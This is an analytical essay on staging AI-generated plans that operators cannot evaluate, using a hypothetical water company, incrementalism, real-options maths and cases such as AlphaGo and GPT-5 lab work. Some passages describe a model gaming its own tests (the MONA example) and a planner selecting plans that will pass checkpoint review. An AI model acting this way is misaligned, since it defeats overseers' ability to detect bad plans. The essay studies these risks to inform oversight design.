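# Carrying out AI-generated plans in stages when the operators cannot evaluate them

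## What it means to carry out a plan nobody can check, in stages

Staged execution means carrying out one part of a long plan, looking at what has happened, and then deciding whether to carry out the next. Engineers, investors and governments have long carried out their own plans this way. The practice raises new questions when an AI system has written the plan and the people who must act on it cannot judge whether it is good. They can still stop, but they cannot say, at the start or at any stopping point, why the plan as a whole should achieve its aim.

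In the simplest setting, an AI system only answers questions and has no machinery, money or network access of its own. Somebody asks it how to reach a goal, and it returns a plan of many steps. The AI system is the *planner*, and the people who carry out the plan are the *operators*. *Reviewers* decide whether to continue; they may be the operators themselves, a board or a regulator. A plan is *opaque* when the operators can follow its steps but cannot judge its overall merit or its purpose.

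Carrying out an AI-generated plan takes judgement. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that proposes drug candidates and laboratory tests for them, while researchers do the bench work. To test how well retinal cells swallow debris, Robin suggested using labelled fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were what they could get, and they knew enough cell biology to judge the substitution. Operators who cannot evaluate a plan will make similar substitutions with no way of telling which ones matter.

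### The water company

Suppose a water company has bacteria in its pipes. Crews flush the pipes and the tests come out clean, but the bacteria keep coming back. The engineers have tried the usual remedies, so they ask an AI system for a plan to end the problem for good. It produces a long plan with two stages. In stage one, the company changes its treatment chemistry and joins two pipe networks that have always run separately. In stage two, it builds new treatment works and closes the old ones.

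The engineers can follow every instruction, including the doses and the order for opening the valves, and can confirm that their crews can do the work. But none of them can explain why this combination should succeed where the usual remedies failed, or why the networks have to be joined before the new works are built. When they ask, the planner's answer depends on an interaction between pipe deposits, flow and microbes that none of them has encountered before.

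Knowing that a plan is feasible is useful, but only slightly. OpenAI had its language model GPT-5 design experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. Before any experiment ran, software checked that the laboratory's equipment could carry it out, which removed designs that looked plausible only on paper. A pointless experiment could pass that check as easily as a brilliant one. The water engineers' confidence in their crews is similarly about whether the plan can be carried out, not whether it is a good plan.

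### Length, missing concepts and hidden purpose

Operators may fail to evaluate a plan for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A plan may just be too long to check. The operators know the ideas used in every step, and any one of them could judge any one page, but the steps affect each other, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of steps. A plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps, and one with 200 has 19,900, not counting interactions that involve three or more steps. More reviewers and more time help here, because the reviewers could in principle understand everything in the plan.

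Extra reading time helps much less when the plan rests on concepts the operators lack. An engineer in 1800 could have followed instructions for dosing a reservoir with chlorine. But without the germ theory of disease, he could not have explained why fewer people should fall ill, however carefully he studied the instructions. He would have needed someone to teach him the missing science and some way to test whether it was true.

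Reviewers can also misjudge a short, familiar plan when its steps serve an end other than the stated one. Joining the two water networks might dilute the contamination at the company's sampling points until the tests no longer detect it, which would improve the readings without improving the water. A planner could propose this without ill will if it had learned to produce good readings. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a small case of this, in which a language model first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training by reward led the model to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass them. The tests were correct, so a reviewer who looked at them alone would have found nothing false.

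Operators may not know which of these difficulties they face. A page of unfamiliar chemistry looks the same to them whether it describes a real discovery or makes a step with some other purpose look legitimate. Asking the planner for an explanation helps when the plan is too long to follow, and sometimes when operators lack the concepts to understand it. If the plan has a hidden purpose, though, the explanation may help to hide it.

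### Move 37

Operators who refuse every step they cannot understand will sometimes refuse a good one. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then among the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so unconventionally that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone proved to be in exactly the right position about a hundred moves later, and AlphaGo won. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and has an interest in the story, but outside analysis supports the move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a separate Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

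Google's data gave a human player a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same odds, and it led to his only win of the match.

The example may not carry over to a water supply. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was good because Go's reward is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won, and AlphaGo trained on exactly that. When the measure of success may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands could be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the measure fails in unfamiliar conditions. People cannot reliably tell these apart, or even notice that they need to. The choice of example also involves some hindsight, because baffling moves that turn out to be blunders do not become famous.

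The timing matters to anyone who hopes to rely on stopping points. If a panel of experts had stopped the game at move 40 to review AlphaGo's play, it would have had the commentators' poor opinion of the move and almost no results to weigh against it. The evidence that the move was good appeared only many moves later, after AlphaGo had kept playing.

Human players who borrowed AlphaGo's ideas had a related difficulty. According to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), professionals were trying some of its unfamiliar opening moves in tournaments, although nobody fully understood how those moves led to victory. The moves had not brought them clearly consistent wins, perhaps because the players did not know how best to continue. Most of a step's value may depend on the steps the planner would have taken next, and operators who stop after the first few steps do not get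 that value.

### Stages, checkpoints and the cost of stopping

A *checkpoint* is a point at which reviewers decide whether to continue, change or stop the plan. A *stage* is the part of the plan that operators carry out between two checkpoints. A pause while concrete sets is a checkpoint only if somebody has the authority to refuse the next stage. The water company puts its checkpoint after stage one, before it signs any contract for the new works.

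The *exit cost* is what it costs to stop after a stage and reach an acceptable state. For the water company, this includes the cost of separating the networks again, going back to the old chemistry or finding a better one, and testing until the supply is safe. It excludes money already spent, such as the bill for stage one, because the company has lost that money whether it goes on or not.

*Commitment* is the loss of acceptable alternatives to continuing as a result of completing a stage. It is easy to confuse with exit cost, and the two often rise together, but commitment can grow while exit cost stays low. For example, a company may have lost two of its four acceptable alternatives, yet one of the remaining two may cost little. Money already spent is a poor guide to either commitment or exit cost. A company may build a large pilot plant beside the old works without losing any alternatives,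 while opening one valve between two networks may disturb deposits in the pipes that no crew can put back.

### Plans that change, and what reviewers look at

The water company could receive the whole plan on the first day, or it could receive stage two only after reporting the results of stage one. If it receives a fixed plan at the start, the reviewers know in advance what the planner expects to happen and can compare that forecast with the outcome. Outside experts can also study stage two while the crews carry out stage one. If stage two comes later, the planner can adapt it to the results of stage one, but the reviewers have to agree to stage one before anybody has seen the stage two that it will lead to.

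Revising a plan after a failed stage can rescue it. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a month-long project in which an AI system chose a research goal, removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, and planned 384 experiments towards it. Chemists adjusted the plan and a robotic laboratory carried it out. Nearly every experiment failed to remove the nitrogen. The chemists then made further checks and found that two ingredients used in almost all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI system had foreseen. With one of those ingredients replaced and other conditions changed, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, followed by six of a final seven.

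If the team had followed the original plan exactly, it would have ended with one success and many failures. Revising the plan was only half of what prevented this. A *review of results* checks whether a stage did what people expected, and here the stage had not. The repair came from a *review of reasons*, which examines why the stage turned out as it did and why the next one should follow from it. The chemists could do this because they understood chemistry. Reviewers of an opaque plan can always look at results, but how much of the reasoning they can examine depends on what makes the plan opaque.

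### GPT-5 in the laboratory

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) gives a fuller first-hand account of people carrying out an AI system's proposals round by round. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to take them up and copy them. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure. Scientists carried them out, uploaded the data, and gave the model no guidance beyond answering clarifying questions.

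The work had two halves, which happen to match the two kinds of plan. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions for joining the DNA in each of five rounds, 44 in all, and received the best results of each round before proposing the next. It proposed 13 procedures for getting bacteria to take up the DNA in a single batch, and the scientists kept the best. The five rounds yielded a 2.6-fold improvement and the single batch a 36-fold improvement. Together they produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA. The two halves dealt with different problems, and one may just have had more room for improvement, so the results don't show that one batch works better than five rounds.

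Reviewers checking the reasons for each step might well have rejected the procedure that performed best in the single batch. It involved spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and suspending them again. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they regard these cells as fragile, but the cells tolerated it. This was like move 37 on a very small scale, except that the result was known within days.

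The early results were also misleading. The scientists measured each reaction only once in the first screening, and when they retested the eight best joining reactions, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI suspects that one lucky outlier could advance a whole family of reactions to later rounds. Retesting confirmed the strongest candidate's improvement. The scientists then tested the proposed explanation, which credited the gain to two added proteins working together. Either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard one, but adding both made it better.

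Who analyses the results also matters. Robin analyses the data from the experiments it proposes, and it calculated that one drug, ripasudil, increased the retinal cells' uptake of debris 7.5-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues report that the increase was 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both analyses favour the drug, but a reviewer weighing the cost of a next stage would want to know which figure to believe.

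The cloning experiments were close to ideal for staged work. A round took a day or two, counting bacterial colonies gave a clear measure of success, and a failed reaction could be thrown away, so little was lost by stopping. The scientists also knew enough to test the mechanism once they had seen it work. The water company has none of these advantages. Its contamination comes and goes, so a run of clean tests may mean little, and people drink the water while stage one is under way. At the checkpoint, its reviewers will have a set of readings and an explanation that they still cannot follow. Planners, investment theorists and AI safety researchers disagree about how much the chance to stop helps people who do not understand the plan they are carrying out.

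## The case for small steps and correction

The best-known argument for small steps comes from the study of government. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, made it for people who, much like the water engineers, have to decide about something too complicated to understand as a whole.

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagines an official in charge of policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the official would rank every relevant value, outline every possible policy (from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls), and work out which one best serves those values. Nobody can do this, so in practice the official tries to keep prices level, bears a few other goals in mind, and compares a handful of policies similar to the present one. This approach became known as *incrementalism*.

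In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) noted that the US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more. He doubted that any person or committee could know it all well enough to make the necessary comparisons. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but somebody still has to fit the parts together. Trying harder to see everything might make decisions worse, because it overtaxes people who are already at their limit. Lindblom quoted Charles Hitch of the research institute RAND, who thought that simple models could capture most of what matters in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost none of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

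### How the method works

An incrementalist considers only policies that differ slightly from the current one, and studies only how they differ. She does not have to settle her goals first. Lindblom observes that analysts find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they consider particular policies. Committee members can also agree on a sales tax for quite different reasons.

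Lindblom gives four reasons why a series of small steps should avoid serious and lasting mistakes. An official can learn from earlier steps of the same sort what the next one will probably do. He need not make a large jump, whose effects nobody could predict. He can test the prediction behind each step as he takes the next. He can usually correct an error sooner than if he made a few big changes years apart. He also needs less theory, according to *Muddling Through*, the University of Utah's teaching notes on Lindblom's article.

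In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered the complaint that his method limits governments to slow change. He argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare major reform, partly because small changes provoke less opposition.

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, had already given similar advice in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal engineer expects to make mistakes. He compares the results he expected with those he got, watches for unwanted side effects, and avoids any reform too complex for him to tell which cause had which effect.

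By that last rule, the water company's first stage is badly designed because it changes the chemistry and joins the networks at once. If the water gets better or worse, the engineers will not know which change was responsible. But changing one thing at a time can also mislead. The two proteins in OpenAI's cloning experiments helped only in combination, so a scientist who had tested them one at a time would have rejected both.

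David Collingridge applied similar reasoning to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. Early in the 20th century, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars was much concerned with the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

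Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. *The Management of Scale* (1992) lists signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including large units, heavy capital costs, long construction times and dependence on special infrastructure. The water company's new treatment works would have all of them. Joining the two networks could be impossible to reverse if it disturbed deposits, yet the connecting pipe would have hardly any of these signs.

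### Other people as a safeguard

Lindblom argues that an official who ignores most of a policy's consequences will not necessarily do harm, because other people can respond to them. In his example, a president and his advisers plan a large road-building programme for defence, traffic and economic development. They ignore road deaths, demolished homes, the profits of toll roads and church attendance. When the proposal reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities object, and the programme changes. Other interests put pressure on the officials who carry it out. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for a remedy, perhaps without connecting the problem with the roads.

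Each party neglects a great deal, but different parties neglect different things. Lindblom's term for this is *partisan mutual adjustment*, in which many decision-makers adapt to one another without anyone being in charge of the whole. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), summarises the underlying belief that every important value or interest has a watchdog. By 1979, Lindblom accepted that some interests have much stronger watchdogs than others.

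### What carries over to an opaque plan

Incrementalists never required anyone to understand the whole, so they would not reject a plan just because it is opaque. Lindblom suggests that the rationality of a decision about a complex policy may depend on how accurately the decision-maker predicts its outcome. The water engineers can apply that standard to the planner's forecast of the bacteria counts without knowing why the networks have to be joined.

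The organizations watching for harm don't need to understand the plan either. For example, a hospital that uses mains water for dialysis will notice a harmful change in the water even if no one can explain it.

An AI-generated plan might also make up for a weakness of muddling through. Lindblom admitted in 1959 that his method could lead people to overlook excellent policies because no chain of small steps had suggested them. A Go player who made only slight changes to familiar play would have been unlikely to find move 37. A long plan can point to a distant goal that nobody would have reached by improving the present system a little at a time.

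### Choosing small steps and cutting up a large plan

Imagine two water companies. Each year, the first asks an AI for a few small changes to its current network and picks one. The second accepts a ten-year plan from the AI and carries it out one year at a time. Both lay the same connecting pipe in the first year.

The first company laid the pipe because it seemed worth having on its own. The second laid it because the plan needs it in year seven. Until then, the pipe may be useless or even harmful, since a half-finished reform can be worse than none. If the readings are poor at the end of the year, the first company considers a new set of small changes. The second must continue or give up, unless somebody produces another plan, and the planner may have forecast poor readings at that point anyway.

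The companies also differ in how much they can learn from experience. With every change, the first company's engineers are working on a network they already know how to run, and they have usually seen a similar change before. By year five, the second company may be halfway to a design its engineers do not understand, with a network unlike any they have run. Its past steps are then a poorer guide to the next one, even if the steps are just as small.

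Popper thought the size of a reform mattered less than whether the reformer kept an open mind about how far it should go. The utopian planner has decided in advance that a complete reconstruction is necessary. Operators who divide his blueprint into ten stages can interrupt it more easily, but they have still not reconsidered whether to follow it.

A staged plan also usually has a single designer. Lindblom could excuse individual decision-makers for overlooking things because he expected other people to compensate. He conceded that incrementalism was much harder to defend as a way for a central body to coordinate everything. The water company has one planner and one group of reviewers, so it has lost much of that protection. It can recover some by giving the hospital, neighbouring water companies and outside engineers the power to object to the next stage, but they can only object to harm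 they can see or predict.

### Thresholds and sleeper effects

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner challenged the strongest argument for incrementalism, that people learn from the results of small steps. *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979) argues that people learn little from small steps when effects appear only past a threshold or arrive late.

A *threshold effect* is absent or very small until its cause reaches a certain level, and then it appears suddenly. Suppose deposits in the pipes use up the first 0.6 milligrams of a new disinfectant in every litre of water. The company adds 0.1 milligrams per litre at a time and tests the water after each increase. The bacteria count doesn't change during the first six increases. If the reviewers stop after the fourth increase, they will conclude that the disinfectant doesn't work, although the seventh would have started to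 kill bacteria.

A threshold can also make a dangerous course look safe. Suppose the old joints in the network fail at a pressure of 8 bar. The company starts at 5 bar and raises the pressure by half a bar at a time. By 7.5 bar, it has had five good results in a row. At 8 bar, joints burst all over the city. The earlier results gave no warning, and the damage was widespread even though the last step was small.

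Some projects produce little until they are nearly complete. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argues that the incremental model does not apply to indivisible policies, and uses manned space exploration as his case. A partly built moon rocket cannot land anyone on the moon. A reviewer who demands a benefit from every stage would cancel even good projects of this kind.

A *sleeper effect* is a consequence of a step that appears only after the operators have taken later steps. Suppose stage one of the water company's new chemistry slowly dissolves the protective scale inside lead pipes, and lead starts to reach the taps 18 months later. The company carries out one stage every six months. The reviewers find nothing wrong at the checkpoints before stages two and three. The lead appears in month 18, just as stage four is due to begin. The reviewers suspect stage three, because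 it was the latest change, and reverse it, but lead continues to reach the taps. If stage two also damaged the scale, with the same delay, a second rise will follow in month 24.

These examples show why operators cannot rely on results alone, without any theory. Five good pressure tests are reassuring only if there is reason to think that no threshold lies just ahead, and a clean checkpoint only if any harm would have shown up by then. Both judgements depend on knowing something about how pipes behave. Goodin returns to the subject in *Political Theory and Public Policy*, in a chapter on overcoming the errors of incrementalism, within the part of the book on the need for theory. Operators of an opaque plan may have no suitable theory except the one the planner gives them, which they cannot check.

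Lindblom's example of churchmen suggests one answer to the problem of late effects, which is to correct them once they appear. The churchmen can try to bring people back to church without knowing why attendance fell, and starting ten years late does not matter much. But this answer depends on decisions being reversible, which Pal identifies as one of the assumptions behind incrementalism. It would not work for a child's exposure to lead, which nobody can undo.

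Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how Americans had regulated risky technologies, recommends a more cautious kind of trial and error that starts with strict precautions and relaxes them as evidence comes in. Biologists did this with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, beginning under tight containment rules and gradually loosening them when the feared accidents did not happen. In the same way, the water company could confine the new chemistry to one small district and supply bottled water there. It could also dig up one old joint and pressurise it until it broke, though that would be a deliberate experiment rather than a small step. These precautions help most when somebody can say what might go wrong. The engineers know that old joints burst, but they may not know what to fear from an interaction that only the planner has described.

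### Mixed scanning

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called *mixed scanning* in 1967. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines it as a combination of fundamental decisions and incremental ones that prepare for them or work out their details, with rules for moving effort between the two levels as the situation changes. Etzioni's original illustration was a weather satellite with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other looks closely at places where the first has picked up something unusual.

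Etzioni thought incrementalists had misdescribed how governments work. *Mixed-Scanning Revisited* (Etzioni, 1999) gives the example of the Truman Doctrine, the United States' commitment after the Second World War to contain the Soviet Union. American officials then made many small decisions about Greece, Turkey and Iran, but nobody could properly understand them without knowing about the doctrine. Similarly, operators who adopt a ten-stage plan on the first day make the fundamental decision then, and at each checkpoint they may only be deciding how to carry it out.

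In *The Active Society* (1968), Etzioni turned the idea into practical rules. He advised decision-makers to divide both the work and the spending into stages, keep something in reserve, and put costly and irreversible steps late where they can. He also advised them to review the whole course at fixed intervals, even when all seems well, and whenever a series of apparently sensible steps has led them into deeper trouble. The water company's plan may break the rule about order, because stage one could disturb the deposits. Reviews of the whole course might catch a sleeper effect that stage-by-stage reviews missed, if they went back far enough.

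There is little evidence on whether mixed scanning works better than incrementalism. Etzioni says that his proposal prompted steady discussion but very little empirical research. Similarly, *Incrementalism*, an anniversary essay in the journal that published Lindblom's 1959 article, says that his applied theory was much cited but did not produce a vibrant research programme.

An incrementalist can object that decision-makers lack the wide-angle camera. If they could survey the fundamental options well enough to choose among them, they would have less need for small steps. In 1979, Lindblom welcomed broad, speculative and even utopian thinking about the future, but only as a supplement to incremental analysis. He thought the usual remedy for poor incrementalism was to practise it more skilfully.

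The objection is stronger when the plan is opaque. A meteorologist can recognise a storm from above because she knows what storms look like, but the water engineers might miss a serious flaw in the outline of the whole plan. They could still use a broad review to answer simpler questions, such as which old works would be gone by the end and how many people would depend on the new ones. Or they could follow Lindblom more closely and ask the planner for several small changes to the present network, each worth making even if nothing followed it. They would then give up any benefit that only the long plan could bring.

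## The value of being able to stop, in numbers

Economists put a price on the right to stop. An investor who buys a *call option* on a share gets the right to buy that share at a fixed price before a certain date. If the share price falls, she lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it. A *real option* applies the same idea to physical projects. A company makes a small investment first, which buys it the right, but not the duty, to make a larger one later. The water company's stage one would then be the price of an option on the new treatment works.

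This reasoning can justify starting a plan that nobody would adopt as a whole. It is attractive when a plan is opaque because nobody has to understand why the plan should work, though it does require numbers.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Real-options reasoning has some of its roots in environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered developments that permanently change the environment. Their example, as Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they keep it this year, they can still log it later, when they know more about its value, but they can't undo logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should reduce their estimate of logging's expected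 benefits to account for the choices it removes.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Officials who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested a prediction of Henry's theory, that people will commit themselves less today if they expect to learn more before their later choices. The participants' choices strongly supported it.

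A worked example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* helps explain why averages mislead. Developing a forest later is worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. If the two cases are equally likely, keeping the forest is worth 190 on average, so an official who has to choose today will keep it. An official who can find out first will keep a valuable forest and develop an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. The chance to find out before choosing is therefore worth 40.

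Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A and B are the uncertain payoffs of two courses of action, and E means the average weighted by probability, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The first term is the average payoff to someone who learns the facts before choosing. The second is the payoff to someone who chooses using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a person can always ignore what she learns, and it is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice. Fisher adds that the right to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, and that what she learns has value only if she can still act on it.

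### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their simple examples, which Fisher restates, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth about 773 in today's money. A firm that builds now because 600 is more than zero gives up the option to wait, which is worth the difference of 173.

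The firm can learn next year's price by waiting, but the water company can't learn much about the new chemistry that way. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* distinguishes between these situations. A firm faces *input cost uncertainty* when the prices of labour and materials may change whatever it does. It faces *technical uncertainty* when it doesn't know how much time, effort and material a project will take and can find out only by carrying it out. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the harder case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The water company may be in that position if it can't separate its networks after joining them.

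Option reasoning can therefore lead to opposite advice depending on where information comes from. If it comes from waiting, option reasoning tends to favour holding back. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* reports that firms could invest far too much if they only compared expected benefits with costs, even when they were only moderately uncertain about the finished project's value. If information comes only from acting, option reasoning can favour starting a project that looks unprofitable.

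*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyzes sequential development projects, in which the investor pays the costs stage by stage, receives the benefits only at the end, and can abandon the project along the way. If she had to commit to the whole project at the start, she should go ahead only if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs. If she can review the project as it proceeds, she should sometimes start even when they don't, because she will finish only if the news is good. For example, drilling an oil field may lose money on average, but it can still be worth paying for a cheap seismic test and drilling only if the results are encouraging.

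Under some simplifying assumptions, Roberts and Weitzman derive an exact rule. Let μ be the expected final benefit, σ its standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain it is) and C the expected cost of finishing the project. The investor should continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random quantity that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y in the cases where it comes out at μ or higher. It rises with σ, so greater uncertainty makes a project more attractive to an investor who can stop. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it can pay to continue even when the expected benefit is negative before she subtracts any costs. She would abandon the project before collecting a negative benefit.

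Roberts and Weitzman also advise investors who can choose the order of the stages to begin with those that provide the most information for their cost. An aircraft developer, for instance, can learn a great deal from wind-tunnel tests on small models before spending most of the budget.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the theory to American proposals for making liquid fuel from coal. Politicians were debating a crash programme to produce one or two million barrels a day. Weitzman and colleagues thought the politicians should instead ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further. Estimates of its cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, a $10 billion development programme was worth funding as long as the expected cost was no more than $11 a barrel above the price of imported oil. Development could be worthwhile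 even though an industry with that premium would lose money on every barrel, because the government would build the industry only if the cost turned out to be lower than expected. They also suspected that three or four stopping points would be almost as good as continuous review.

These arguments hold only if information arrives before the large commitment and the decision-maker is able to stop and willing to do so when the news is bad. Roberts and Weitzman value each stage by assuming that the investor will follow the best rule at every later stage. Managers who refuse to abandon failing projects don't follow that rule.

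### The water company's calculation

Suppose stage one costs the water company 10 million and stage two costs 90 million. The plan has a 0.5 probability of being good. If the company completes the plan, a good one yields 160 million, while a bad one yields nothing and does a further 60 million of damage.

If the company commits itself to both stages on the first day, the plan is worth

−100 + 0.5 × 160 − 0.5 × 60 = −50.

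Now suppose that a review after stage one tells the company for certain whether the plan is good. The company pays 10 in either case. If the plan is good, it spends another 90 to gain 160, which leaves 70. If the plan is bad, it stops. The plan is now worth

−10 + 0.5 × 70 = +25.

The entire gain of 75 comes from avoiding stage two when the plan is bad, which saves 150 half of the time. Nobody has to improve the plan or understand it better to get this gain.

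Fisher's formula separates the value of the information from its cost. If the company had to choose after stage one without a review, it would stop, because continuing would lose 40 on average. Stopping brings no further gain or loss, so the second term in the formula is zero. With a perfect review, the choice is worth 35 on average, so the information is worth 35. The company pays 10 for it.

Weitzman and colleagues use a two-stage example of the same form, in which stage one reveals whether the final benefit will be higher or lower than expected by a certain amount, with equal chances. They conclude that the investor should begin if the expected benefit plus this amount exceeds twice the cost of stage one plus the cost of stage two. The cost of stage one counts twice because the investor always pays it but pays for stage two only half of the time. The water company's expected benefit is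 50, and the good and bad outcomes lie 110 above and below it. The expected benefit plus this amount is 160, and the costs under the rule come to 110, so the company should begin.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they pass 90% of good plans, and let q be the *false pass rate*, the share of bad plans that the checkpoint lets through. Each bad plan that gets through costs the company 90 for stage two and 60 in damage. The value of staging becomes

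−10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 70 − 0.5 × q × 150 = 21.5 − 75q.

If the checkpoint lets through one bad plan in ten, staging is worth +14. The value falls to zero when q, the share of bad plans let through, is about 0.29. A checkpoint that catches seven bad plans in ten would therefore leave the company slightly worse off on average than if it had never begun.

If q is 1, the value is −53.5, which is worse than having no checkpoint, because the reviewers catch no bad plans and still reject one good plan in ten. But passing a bad plan loses more (150) than rejecting a good one forfeits (70), so it doesn't follow that the reviewers should simply pass more plans.

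The calculation changes once the company has paid for stage one, because it can't get the 10 back. After a pass, it should then continue if q is below 0.42 and stop if q is above that. If q is 0.35, for example, the company shouldn't start the plan, but it should continue if it has already started and the plan passes. A company that knew its q was above 0.42 could limit its loss to 10 by stopping, or lose nothing by never starting. It loses 53.5 only if it trusts a review that catches nothing.

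A reviewer who recognises a bad plan and continues anyway does the same damage as one who fails to notice, so q has to include both. The calculation also assumes the company can stop without paying anything more. Any exit cost would reduce the value of staging further.

### Guessing the odds

An oil company can check its past seismic tests against what its drills later found, but the water engineers have no comparable record of plans like this one. The 0.5 probability that the plan is good is a guess, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The last column assumes that reviewers pass 90% of good plans.

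| Probability that the plan is good | Value of committing at once | Value of staging with a perfect review | False pass rate at which staging breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −116 | +4 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | −83 | +14.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −50 | +25 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 | −17 | +35.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | +16 | +46 | None: staging gains even if every bad plan passes |

Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the probability is 0.35 or 0.65. At 0.65, the company can let through more than half of all bad plans, but at 0.35 it has to catch almost nine out of ten. People who can't judge the plan can't say with much confidence which row applies.

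The false pass rate is also a guess. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the investor knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption adds further uncertainty. Their rule also applies only when small amounts of information change beliefs by small amounts, so it doesn't cover sudden breakthroughs or setbacks, such as old pipes bursting at 8 bar after holding at 7.5.

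A planner can also raise q by choosing plans that are likely to pass. Suppose the checkpoint passes 10% of bad plans when nobody has selected them to pass review. Now suppose the planner has only bad plans, but writes ten, predicts how the reviewers will judge each one after stage one, and submits one that will pass, if there is one. If each plan has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. This raises q from 0.10 to 0.65 and lowers the value of staging from +14 to about −27, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

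This calculation is pessimistic about the planner in some ways, since real planners may also have good plans to offer and may be bad at predicting reviews. But q could rise even without deliberate selection, if the planner had learned from operators' approval to favour plans that look good at the checkpoint.

Weitzman and colleagues rule out a similar problem by assuming that the estimate of the fuel's cost is a true average, with no tendency to drift up or down as new information arrives. They mention that earlier cost estimates had tended to drift, and assume that analysts correct for this immediately. To make the same correction, the water company's reviewers would need to know how much the planner's selection had skewed its forecasts toward optimism.

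Even when analysts understand a decision fairly well, the option's value may not be the most important thing to measure. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, the water company might gain more by checking whether the damage could be 200 instead of 60 than by refining its estimate of the option's value.

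### Limiting losses without knowing the odds

People who defend staging can reply that the company can limit what it can lose without knowing the odds. Economists often distinguish *risk*, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. In *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, Bouglet and Vergnaud study irreversible decisions under total uncertainty. Their decision-maker uses the *max-min* rule, which means she picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad.

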